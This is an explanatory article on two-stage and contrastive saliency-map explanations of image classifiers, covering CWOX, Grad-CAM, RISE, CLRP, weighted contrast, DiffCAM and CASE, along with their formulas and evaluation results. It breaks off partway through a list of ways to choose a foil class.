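# Two-stage explanations of image classifiers: an overall account followed by a contrast between classes, and how they are evaluated

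## Why explaining only the top class is not enough

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "screwdriver", "cello" or "northern fulmar". The classifiers discussed here are deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular photograph got a particular label. Explainable AI is the field that studies how to explain such decisions. For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap laid over the photograph, marking the pixels that counted towards a label. Most methods produce a heatmap for only one class, normally the one the classifier ranked first.

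Two-stage explanations cover more of a classifier's output than explanations of the top class alone. They show which parts of the image support which groups of likely classes, and then what separates the classes within each group. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes the main example, the contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX). Its case for CWOX starts from a defect in one-class heatmaps that is easy to miss because noticing it takes two heatmaps.

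### What a classifier outputs

A classifier does not output a label directly. For each class it computes a raw score, the *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function known as softmax then turns the logits $y_1,\dots,y_c$ of the $c$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{y_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{c} e^{y_s}}$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so one class can gain only if others lose. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in many experiments in this area, has 1,000 classes, so every photograph gets 1,000 probabilities, most of them close to zero. The few classes that hold most of the probability for an image are its *top classes*, and the familiar one-word answer is the first of them. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues include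 the most probable classes until their total passes 0.95, up to a maximum of five classes.

### How a saliency map comes about

A saliency map gives each pixel a number for its importance to one class. The heatmap is this map drawn in colour. CWOX takes its saliency maps from an existing method, called the *base explainer*. Two methods recur as base explainers.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer of the network. That layer holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps. Each grid responds to some visual pattern and preserves its rough position in the image. For a chosen class $c$, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the logit $y^c$ with respect to every cell of a feature map $A^k$, meaning how fast the logit would rise if that cell's value rose a little. Averaging these gradients over the $Z$ cells gives the feature map a single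 weight, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero (the job of the function ReLU):

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The resulting heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and is enlarged to the size of the photograph. The only logit used in the calculation is $y^c$.

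RISE needs nothing from inside the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw a random 7-by-7 grid of cells, each switched on with probability one half, enlarge it smoothly with a random shift, and multiply the photograph by it so that some regions go dark. They run the classifier on the darkened picture and record its score for the class. Then they do it again, 4,000 times for one network and 8,000 for another. With $I$ for the image, $M_i$ for the masks and $f$ for the class score, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

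$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

which is roughly the average score over the masks that left that pixel visible. A pixel matters if the class does well whenever the pixel is there.

### The screwdriver and the syringe

Xie and colleagues ran two photographs that ImageNet labels "screwdriver" through GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. For one image, GoogLeNet gave screwdriver a probability of 0.49 and syringe 0.38. For the other, it gave syringe 0.50 and screwdriver 0.38. In both cases, the logits of the two classes differ by only about a quarter of a point.

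Suppose a user sees only the Grad-CAM map for the top class. For the first image, the label is correct and the heatmap gives no sign that "syringe" was a close second. For the second image, the label is wrong, but the heatmap would have fit the correct label just as well. If the user sees the maps for both classes, they look almost identical for either image. The user learns that GoogLeNet has trouble telling the two classes apart, but not what it uses to separate them. Xie and colleagues imagine giving someone the two maps and the two labels separately and asking them to match each map to its label, which they call "virtually an impossible task". When they contrast the classes instead, essentially by subtracting one map from the other, the handle stands out for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe", and the matching becomes easy.

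*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for the same photograph, one of the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other of the evidence for a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. Rudin criticizes the practice of publishing heatmaps for the correct class alone. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for many classes can look alike, and they could do so even for a model that is always wrong. A reader who sees only the correct class's map comes away trusting both the method and the model without grounds for trusting either.

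Xie and colleagues distinguish three modes of explanation:

1. *Individual output explanation* (IOX): a saliency map for one class, usually the first.
2. *Simple whole-output explanation* (SWOX): one ordinary saliency map for each top class, with no comparison between them.
3. *Contrastive whole-output explanation* (CWOX): for each top class, a heatmap of the pixels that support it more than the other top classes.

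The word "holistic" in Xie and colleagues' title means the same as "whole-output", in that the explanation covers all the top classes for *one image*. It is easily confused with "global", which in explainable AI normally describes an account of the model over all images. Selvaraju and colleagues make this distinction when they set aside techniques that synthesise a picture to excite some unit of the network, because such pictures "visualize a model overall and not predictions for specific input images". Xie and colleagues classify CWOX as a local method, so their phrase "overall understanding of model behaviour" overstates what a holistic explanation can give. A user who completely understands the screwdriver photograph has learned only how GoogLeNet handled that photograph. CWOX does use many images beforehand to work out which classes belong together, but the explanation it gives the user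 concerns a single image.

### The argument, premise by premise

An explanation needs to account for the classifier's output, which is a probability distribution over classes. How much is lost by explaining only the top class depends on the image. In one example from Xie and colleagues' supplement, ResNet50, another convolutional network, classifies an image of a padlock. It ranks necklace first at 0.130, barely ahead of whistle at 0.127, followed by magnetic compass, stopwatch and wall clock, which still gets 0.069. Explaining only "necklace" covers 13% of the probability, and padlock is not among the top five classes. In another example, a photograph of an electric guitar gets 0.90 for the correct class and 0.03 for the next, so explaining only the top class leaves out little.

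*A map for one class does not show how the same pixels affect the scores of other classes.* Wang and Wang (2022) demonstrate the problem in *Why Not Other Classes?* with a linear classifier, where the logit of class $t$ is $\sum_i w_i^t x_i$ and the standard measure of feature $i$'s contribution is $w_i^t x_i$. Adding the same amount $\delta$ to that feature's weight for every class raises every logit by $\delta x_i$, so the softmax probabilities do not change. But the feature's measured contribution to every class also rises by $\delta x_i$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily large, this measure can be inflated without changing the classification, and so does not explain it.

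Wang and Wang also show the problem in a real network, which gives their photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for albatross. They blur the pixels that Grad-CAM marks as counting against albatross. This should raise the albatross probability or leave it roughly unchanged, but it falls to 0.013, while the fulmar probability rises to 0.953. Most features of the bird support both classes but support the fulmar more, and a map built from the albatross logit alone cannot show this.

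Wang and Wang themselves limit this premise to explanations of the *logit*. A probability already depends on every class through the softmax denominator, and they prove that, for gradient methods, explaining the probability amounts to a weighted contrast with the other classes. The *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) singles out this equivalence as the paper's real contribution. RISE also uses probabilities, so a single RISE map reflects the other classes more than a single Grad-CAM map does, but it still doesn't show the user which of those classes influenced it.

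*Separate maps for all the top classes can coincide.* If they never did, SWOX would be enough. Grad-CAM does not always produce coinciding maps like those in the screwdriver case. In Selvaraju and colleagues' best-known example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog. *When saliency goes off on a tangent* (2021) compares several saliency methods on the two most likely classes of an image and reports that only Grad-CAM picked out separate parts for a hummingbird and a whistle, and for an English springer and a border collie.

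This result is predictable for similar classes, though, and *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains why. When Grad-CAM works on the last layer before a linear classifier, the weight $\alpha_k^c$ equals, up to a constant, the classifier's weight linking feature map $k$ to class $c$. Two classes with similar classifier weights therefore get similar heatmaps on any image. Most pairs of classes have dissimilar weights after training, but some stay close, and these are the pairs people most want explained. The paper's example is two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. Grad-CAM highlights the blue body for both. The problem can also affect more than two classes. For a photograph that ResNet50 labels hoopskirt (0.54), gown (0.22) and groom (0.14), Xie and colleagues describe the three Grad-CAM maps as "essentially the same", even though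 a groom is a man and the other two classes are garments.

*People who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this and not that?"* Xie and colleagues take this premise from Tim Miller's 2019 survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and Wang and Wang draw on the same literature. It is the weakest of the premises because it concerns the explanations people prefer and the questions they have in mind. A preference for contrast doesn't guarantee that a contrastive heatmap will help anyone understand a neural network better.

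If all four points hold, an explanation should cover every top class and contrast each with the others. The argument is much weaker when the classifier is confident or when the top classes correspond to separate objects in the image. In those cases, one or two plain saliency maps would be enough.

### Would printing the probabilities do?

If the concern is that a user shown one heatmap will miss the classifier's uncertainty, one alternative is to print "screwdriver 0.49, syringe 0.38" under the photograph. This requires no extra runs of the network, whereas RISE requires thousands for each map.

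The objection is right about uncertainty. Xie and colleagues compare a user who gets one map with a user who gets two, and say the second user realises that the classifier is uncertain between two classes. But the second user also gets a second label, and the two labels with their scores would have been enough to show that uncertainty.

The probabilities don't show whether the classifier used the same evidence for each class. In slides also titled *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Nevin Zhang (2024), one of the paper's co-authors, lists two reasons why a classifier may give high probabilities to two classes at once: they can be competing labels for one object, or they can belong to different objects in the same picture. Probabilities such as 0.49 and 0.38 are consistent with either. The classifier may be unable to decide what one object is, or it may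 have recognised both objects perfectly well but been unable to give both a high probability because softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Class scores can mislead readers about which classes compete for the same object. For a photograph with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left, ResNet50 gives cello 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. Heatmaps show that the class competing with "cello" for the same object is "violin", in fourth place. From the scores alone, a reader would take acoustic guitar for the closest rival, although the guitar is a different instrument on the other side of the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues give a similar example from a network whose scores do not have to sum to 1. A photograph of two birds gets "bird" at 100% and "person" at 39%, and the RISE map for "person" lands mostly on the left-hand bird, which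 the score alone could not show.

The reply depends on a base explainer that can separate classes when the classifier does, and not all explainers can. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class's score backwards through the network layer by layer, to a photograph of a zebra and an African elephant. It produced the same map for both classes, highlighting both animals. Their contrastive version separated the two, so the network did have information that distinguished the animals, but the plain maps did not show it. Matching heatmaps are therefore only a weak sign that two classes rely on the same evidence, unless the same explainer has produced different maps for objects in separate parts of an image, as Grad-CAM did with the cat and the dog.

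Contrasting classes does not answer Rudin's other objection, that a user can know which part of an image a network relies on without knowing what the network does with that part. If a heatmap highlights the handle of the screwdriver, GoogLeNet could be responding to the handle's colour, its thickness or its ridges.

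## Contrastive heatmaps and how they are computed

A contrastive heatmap marks the pixels that support one class more than another. Some methods compare two finished heatmaps, others compare the classes inside the network, and one compares the image with a set of other images. These methods can highlight different pixels in the same image because "more" means something slightly different in each.

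### Fact and foil

Suppose a woman takes the train to work because her car broke down. The breakdown explains why she didn't drive, but not why she didn't stay at home. Philosophers call the event being explained the *fact* and the alternative the questioner has in mind the *foil*. Peter Lipton's essay "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) is a standard reference for the idea, and explainable AI papers usually cite Tim Miller's 2019 survey. In image classification, the fact and the foil are both classes. The fact is the class the heatmap explains, which need not be the classifier's top prediction.

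*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) uses a photograph of a spoonbill as an example. For the question "why spoonbill?", Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body shape and colour. For "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the paper's contrastive method highlights the neck, because a flamingo's neck is longer and S-shaped.

Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contrastive explanation. A *discriminative* explanation points to evidence already in the image that supports the fact over the foil. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change to the image that would switch the classifier's output from the fact to the foil. For the screwdriver that GoogLeNet almost labelled a syringe, a discriminative explanation marks the handle, while a counterfactual one might replace the handle with a plunger and show that the label flips. The counterfactual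 claim is easier to check, since anyone can run the classifier on the altered image. But that image has to be produced first, and Li, Zhao and colleagues object in *DiffCAM* that such edits often fall outside the range of natural images.

Researchers use these words loosely. Li and colleagues call some of their own heatmaps counterfactual, although they mark pixels in an unaltered photograph. Every method in this section is discriminative by Xie and colleagues' definition.

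### Subtracting maps and inverting them

The simplest method takes a saliency map $H_A$ for the fact and a saliency map $H_B$ for the foil, subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel, and sets negative results to zero:

$$\hat H = \mathrm{ReLU}(H_A - H_B)$$

Xie and colleagues trace this idea to Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) and Jianming Zhang and colleagues (2018). Zhang and colleagues' method, contrastive marginal winning probability (contrastive MWP), produces a map by sending a signal for the fact backwards through the network, with neurons in each layer competing for it. It makes a second map in the same way for the foil, "anything but this class", which it represents by reversing the sign of the fact's weights in the last layer. It then subtracts the second map from the first.

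Pei Wang and Nuno Vasconcelos (2020) multiply instead. Their method, SCOUT, multiplies the fact's map by an "inverse" of the foil's map, so that a pixel scores highly if it matters to the fact and doesn't matter to the foil. If both maps run from 0 to 1, the simplest inverse is $1-H_B$:

$$\hat H = H_A \times (1 - H_B)$$

The difference shows up in an invented image of four pixels.

| Pixel | Fact map | Foil map | Subtraction | Multiplication by inverse |
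|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

An ordinary heatmap for the fact would be brightest at pixel 1. Both contrastive methods move the peak to pixel 2, which is highly relevant to the fact and barely relevant to the foil. Pixel 3 ranks second under subtraction, while pixel 1 ranks second under multiplication. Multiplication also gives a little weight to pixel 4, even though that pixel is clearly more relevant to the foil.

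Both differences follow from the identity $H_A(1-H_B) = (H_A-H_B) + H_B(1-H_A)$, in which the last term is never negative. If a pixel has the same value $v$ in both maps, subtraction gives it zero, as a contrast should, but multiplication gives it $v(1-v)$, which is largest when $v$ is one half. Where two maps coincide, as they nearly do for the screwdriver and the syringe, multiplication would therefore produce a ring around the bright region that is unrelated to the difference between the classes. This may partly explain why subtraction beat multiplication in Xie and colleagues' deletion tests, which used SCOUT's multiplication as one variant of the one-stage contrast.

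Subtracting one heatmap from another can mislead when the two are nearly identical, because the small differences that remain may be partly noise. Software usually scales a heatmap's colours to its largest value, so a maximum difference of 0.01 can look as strong as one of 0.5.

The result also depends on how the two maps are scaled. Dividing each map in the table by its own maximum sets pixel 1 to 1.00 in both, so it disappears from the difference. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* criticises contrastive MWP for normalising its maps before subtracting, because the maximum may come from a single noisy pixel, and the whole contrast then depends on that pixel.

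Another problem arises if the base explainer discards negative values before the subtraction, as standard Grad-CAM does. Suppose a pixel counts slightly against the fact ($-0.1$) and heavily against the foil ($-0.6$). The difference is 0.5 in favour of the fact, so the pixel helps answer "why not the foil?". But Grad-CAM sets both values to zero before they are subtracted, so the pixel doesn't appear in the contrastive map. Computing one map from the difference between the two classes' logits avoids this.

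### Contrasting classes inside the network

Gu, Yang and Tresp's contrastive method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that gave the zebra and the elephant the same map. At each layer, LRP shares out every neuron's portion of the class's logit among the neurons below it. Under the most common rule, neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j$$

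where $x_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{ij}^{+}$ is its connection to neuron $j$ above if that connection is positive, and $R_j$ is the portion that neuron $j$ received. A neuron that was silent for this photograph gets nothing, whichever class the calculation started from. Gu and his co-authors argue that this is why the maps coincide. The pattern of active neurons determines which pixels receive relevance, and that pattern is a property of the photograph, so it is the same for every class.

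The relevance of individual pixels does still vary a little from class to class, and the contrastive version, CLRP, isolates that variation. It computes a second map for an artificial foil and keeps the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\mathrm{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\mathrm{dual}})$$

CLRP can build the foil in two ways. One spreads the fact's score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it back. The other reverses the sign of the fact's last-layer weights, as contrastive MWP does. In LRP, the pixel values in a map add up to the score it started from. The fact and foil maps start from the same score, so CLRP can subtract one from the other without normalising them.

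On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, CLRP placed its relevance inside the labelled object more often than LRP did. Gu and his co-authors also replaced a 9-by-9 patch around each map's brightest pixel with average values and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell in two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG16. In AlexNet, it fell by 0.162 with LRP and by 0.209 and 0.203 with the two versions of CLRP. In VGG16, the gain was small, with falls of 0.371 for LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 for CLRP. But guided backpropagation, an older method whose maps hardly change from class to class, scored 0.448 on VGG16, higher than all three. A method can therefore do well on this test by finding important pixels, whether or not they distinguish the classes, so the results are weak evidence that CLRP finds a contrast.

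The paper also acknowledges that CLRP's explanations for similar classes remain similar. This is because CLRP contrasts each class with everything outside it, and largely the same features distinguish a cello from non-cellos and a violin from non-violins.

Wang and Wang's weighted contrast (2022) gives more weight to the foils that the classifier took seriously. If $\phi^t$ is the ordinary explanation of class $t$, and $y_s$ and $p_s$ are the logit and probability of class $s$, then

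$$\phi^t_{\mathrm{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{y_k}} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ are the probabilities that the other classes would have if class $t$ did not exist. For the photograph that GoogLeNet classifies as a screwdriver with probability 0.49 and a syringe with probability 0.38, taking screwdriver as $t$ gives syringe a weight of $0.38/0.51$, or about 0.75. The remaining classes have a combined weight of about 0.25.

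The equivalence with explaining the probability follows from differentiating the softmax function:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t\Big(\nabla y_t - \sum_s p_s \nabla y_s\Big) = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla y_s\Big)$$

The last bracket is the weighted contrast for gradients, and the factor in front of it is the same for every pixel, so computing a map for each foil is unnecessary.

Wang and Wang compared this with two simpler methods. *Mean contrast* subtracts the average explanation of all the other classes. With 1,000 classes, each other class has a weight of about a thousandth, and the result hardly differs from the ordinary explanation. *Max contrast* subtracts only the explanation of the highest-scoring other class, so the maps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other.

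The *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* reran these experiments with new code on nine networks. The team nudged the pixels of each image in the direction given by an explanation. Weighted and max contrast raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, whereas the ordinary explanation and mean contrast mostly raised the logit. This matches the original result, although the team had to correct an equation. They also learned from Wang and Wang that the original experiments had used a nudge three times as large as the published one.

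The clearest numbers in the review come from a network trained on bird species and tested on photographs where the second class had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second class had a 0.288 share of the top two classes' combined probability. Blurring everything except the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as supporting the second class raised its share to 0.461. Doing the same with weighted contrast raised it to 0.759. Keeping only the pixels marked as counting against the second class should lower its share, but with Grad-CAM the share rose to 0.402. With weighted contrast it fell to 0.199.

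The review could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Its maps had much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because Wang and Wang had not described how they drew theirs. The numerical finding is well supported, but the heatmaps a user sees depend on undocumented display choices.

Prabhushankar and colleagues reach almost the same place from a different direction. Training a network involves a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from a target class. They compute the loss as if the foil $Q$ were the right answer for the photograph, and take its gradient with respect to the feature maps in the last convolutional layer. The gradient describes how the network would have to change to prefer $Q$. They then put these gradients into Grad-CAM in place of the usual ones. For classifiers the loss is cross-entropy, which with target $Q$ is $-\log p_Q$, and the gradient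 works out as

$$\nabla(-\log p_Q) = -(1-p_Q)\Big(\nabla y_Q - \sum_{s\neq Q}\alpha_s\nabla y_s\Big)$$

which is the weighted contrast for $Q$ with its sign reversed. The fact $P$ has no special place in the formula and enters only through its own probability. When the classifier is nearly certain of $P$, this hardly matters, and the map does show "why $P$ rather than $Q$". When several classes have substantial probabilities, it shows "why not $Q$", with all the rivals of $Q$ mixed together.

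Prabhushankar and colleagues present examples without scores, but they observe that, for a photograph the network labels "bull mastiff", most of the 999 possible ImageNet foils give the same heatmap, because the dog's face rules out a golf ball and a minibus alike. The heatmap is more specific when the foil is a similar breed, such as "boxer", for which it highlights the snout. A contrast is therefore informative mainly when the foil is a close rival, and the choice of classes to compare matters at least as much as how the heatmap is computed.

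### Photographs as the foil

In DiffCAM, the foil is a group of reference photographs. Like Grad-CAM, it produces a heatmap as a weighted sum of feature maps, but the weights come from comparing the image with the group. Let $z$ be the list of average activations of the feature maps for the image, $\hat\mu$ the mean of the same list over the reference photographs, and $S_v$ a matrix that records how much the reference photographs vary among themselves. The weights are

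$$w^{*} = S_v^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)$$

A feature gets a large weight if the image differs from the reference group on that feature and the group's members have similar values for it. Li and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of $S_v$ to keep its inverse stable. The reference group can contain every other class, one chosen class, or the image's own class. For example, when the group was ordinary handwritten zeros, the heatmaps for zeros that a network had misclassified, mostly as sixes, highlighted broken loops and stray strokes. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues recommend a group of similar classes, and used the 100 nearest class averages in their experiments.

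DiffCAM's formula does not use the classifier's last-layer weights. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the method then works on networks that have never learned any classes. It also changes what the explanation means. In their introductory example, a model predicts whether students pass a language test, relying mostly on their writing scores. One student fails because he reads poorly, although he writes as well as the average student who passed. Grad-CAM would attribute his failure to writing, because the prediction is most sensitive to it, whereas DiffCAM attributes it to reading, because that is where he differs from those who passed. Reading may well be the more useful explanation for the student, but someone auditing the model wants to know what it relied on, and DiffCAM could give a large weight to a feature that the classifier ignored.

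Li and colleagues used bird photographs to compare DiffCAM with GALORE, a later method by the two researchers who developed SCOUT. They checked each heatmap against human annotations of the body parts on which two species differ. For pairs of similar species, DiffCAM scored 0.61 for precision and 0.17 for recall, against GALORE's 0.60 and 0.16. DiffCAM's lead was clearer on the overlap between the highlighted and annotated parts, at 0.20 against 0.15. For randomly paired species, DiffCAM's recall was 0.15 against GALORE's 0.09. These scores measure agreement with what people think separates the species, so a heatmap would score badly if it accurately showed that a classifier relied on the branches the birds sit on.

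### CASE and its overlap test

In *CASE*, Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025) propose a contrastive method and a test of whether a method's heatmaps depend on the class at all. They later revised the paper to add more experiments and a longer account of its limits.

The method, Contrastive Activation for Saliency Estimation (CASE), begins with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class on a set of validation images. For the fact $u$, CASE picks the three classes most often confused with it. It computes the gradient of the fact's score with respect to the feature maps, $\gamma_u$, and the average of the corresponding gradients for the three foils, $\bar\gamma$. It then removes from $\gamma_u$ everything that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$:

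$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2+\epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The heatmap is the sum of the feature maps weighted by what remains, with negative values set to zero.

This projection differs from subtraction. Suppose there are two features, with gradients of 3 and 1 for the fact and 2 and 0 for the foil. Subtraction leaves 1 and 1, so both features favour the fact equally. Projection leaves 0 and 1, which deletes the first feature even though it supports the fact more than the foil. CASE thus identifies evidence that the foils do not share, which is narrower than evidence that favours the fact. In Wang and Wang's albatross photograph, most of the evidence was shared.

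For the test, Williamson and colleagues make one map for the most likely class and another for the second most likely, take the top 5% of pixels in each, and compute how much the two sets overlap. For each of four convolutional networks, they started with 1,000 validation images and kept those the network classified correctly. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checks whether the median overlap is below 50%, and a method passes if the p-value is small. They compared CASE with five methods related to Grad-CAM, which differ in how they weight the feature maps. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet, with two layers for DenseNet.

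| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0179 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.8734 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
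| AblationCAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |

Grad-CAM passes only on DenseNet, and only when it uses the last convolutional layer. That layer has fewer than 20 active channels per class on average, while the normalisation layer after it has about a thousand. Williamson and colleagues conclude that a few selective channels give more distinct maps. They also retrained DenseNet five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and every method passed each time, so the result does not depend on a single training run. When two Grad-CAM maps coincide, the cause could therefore be the choice of layer.

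The claim in the paper's abstract of "nearly identical explanations regardless of the class label" is stronger than the table supports. Excluding CASE and the extra DenseNet layer, the five older methods pass in 10 of 20 cases. A failure means only that the test found no evidence of a median overlap below one half. The images were selected only for being correctly classified, so the second class may often have had a negligible probability. Few users would want to know what separates such a class from the first.

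The test is also easy to pass. Two maps of random noise would pass, since they would share only about 5% of their top pixels. CASE removes shared evidence by design, so low overlap is expected whether or not the remaining pixels matter to the network. The maps' low resolution limits the test further. ResNet's last convolutional layer is a 7 by 7 grid for an image of standard size, so 5% of the picture is about two and a half cells, and the test mostly compares where the two maps peak.

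Williamson and colleagues therefore also deleted the most salient pixels and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class. CASE did about as well as the other methods. On ConvNeXt, the probability fell by 0.205 with CASE, significantly more than with AblationCAM (0.170) and LayerCAM (0.169) and almost the same as with ScoreCAM (0.206). There were no significant differences on ResNet or DenseNet. On VGG, the fall was significantly smaller with CASE (0.132) than with LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147). Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but their table shows a smaller fall for Grad-CAM++ (0.102) than for CASE.

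These results rule out that CASE merely produces noise. They don't establish that it finds what separates two classes, because the measure doesn't account for changes in the foil's probability. Williamson and colleagues point out that a contrastive method might even be expected to do worse on this measure, since deleting shared evidence can lower the predicted class's probability more than deleting distinctive evidence.

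In the revised CASE paper, varying the number of foils between one and ten made almost no difference to either measure. The paper says CWOX could be brittle because it depends on learned clusters of classes, but CASE depends on a confusion matrix, which the paper acknowledges may be unreliable when data are scarce or unbalanced. The experiments did not include CWOX or CLRP, and the paper says this limits any claim that CASE is better than other contrastive methods.

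### Does a difference map answer the question people ask?

The argument for contrastive heatmaps is that people who ask for an explanation have a foil in mind, that an explanation should answer the question they asked, and that a map of the difference between two classes does so.

Papers usually cite Miller's survey to support the first step. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* that nobody had tested whether people's own explanations resemble contrastive ones, and they tested it on text. They asked annotators to mark the words that justified the label in 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. In one version of the task, annotators marked the words that explained why the text describes, for example, a surgeon, and in the other, why it describes a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography.

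Annotators marked about four words on average when the question named a foil and eight when it did not, but they largely chose from the same words. Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) between the two versions of the task ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 across occupations, about the same as among annotators who answered the same question.

Eberle and colleagues found a similar pattern in explanations computed from language models with LRP and two gradient methods, each used with and without a foil. Contrastive explanations matched the human annotations about as well as ordinary ones did, with differences of at most 0.06 when all occupations were combined. On the biographies, the two kinds of model explanation correlated strongly with each other for the three sizes of RoBERTa (0.88 to 0.93) and for GPT-2 (0.74 to 0.78), but less strongly for T5 (0.38 to 0.62). The researchers conclude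 that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

This challenges the first step but does not refute it. If people silently supply a foil whenever they hear a plain "why?", they would pick much the same words in both versions, so the overlap is also compatible with Miller's view. The drop from eight words to four suggests that naming the foil does make people more selective. The study also uses text, with classes that are easy to tell apart, and Eberle and colleagues say that a task with hundreds of closely related labels could turn out differently. They also found that the two kinds of model explanation were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer. CWOX is meant for uncertain cases, where a foil makes the most difference.

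The second step is harder to accept in general, because not every useful question has a foil. Suppose a hospital's classifier recognises two lung diseases partly from a text marker that one scanner prints in the corner of the image. If the marker supports both diseases equally, a contrast between them cancels it and hides a serious fault from the user. An ordinary saliency map would show the marker. The two kinds of map complement each other, because a contrast can also reveal faults that an ordinary map misses. In one of the bird photographs in the reproducibility review, the weighted contrast for the top class concentrated on a few spots of background, which suggested that the network was using something other than the bird to choose between species.

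How well the difference map in the third step answers the contrastive question depends on the method. Weighted contrast is the best supported, because it follows from the classifier's own probabilities and an independent team has confirmed its effect on those probabilities. Subtracting two finished maps is an approximation that can lose evidence against the foil. CASE answers a related question about which evidence the classes don't share, and DiffCAM answers one about how the image differs from other photographs.

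Rudin's objection to ordinary heatmaps, that they show where the evidence is but not what it is, also applies to contrastive ones. In one of Prabhushankar and colleagues' examples, the contrast between a "no right turn" sign and a similar sign highlights the place where the bottom of the arrow is missing. Someone who knows road signs can work out from the heatmap that the missing part is the evidence, but someone comparing two unfamiliar bird species would have no way to tell what a highlighted area meant. This is one motive for explanations that name concepts, such as "long neck", instead of marking pixels.

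## Confusion clusters and the choice of classes to compare

A contrast is informative mainly when the foil is a close rival. The class with the second-highest probability is usually such a rival when a photograph shows one object, but when it shows several, that class may describe a different object in the picture. CWOX therefore sorts classes in advance into *confusion clusters*, groups of classes that a given classifier often ranks highly together, and uses the clusters to choose foils.

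### Five ways to choose a foil

Xie and colleagues list five ways earlier work chooses the foil. The photograph of a cello and a guitar shows what each one misses. ResNet50 ranked violin fourth, behind cello, acoustic guitar and banjo, but violin is the only other top class that refers to the same instrument in the photograph as "cello" does, so an explanation of "cello" should compare those two classes.

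1. *All other classes together*, as in contrastive MWP. The violin gets lost among the rest. If each foil counts in proportion to its probability, as in Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, the violin gets 13% of the weight, while the guitars and the banjo get 78%. The heatmap would mostly show where the cello is.
2. *Any other class*, as in SCOUT. Five top classes make ten pairs, and six of those pairs compare labels for different instruments. The user has no guide to the other four.
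3. *The runner-up.* Here it is the acoustic guitar, on the other side of the picture, and the violin never comes up. Xie and colleagues give Wang and Wang as the example, although only their max contrast relies on the runner-up alone.
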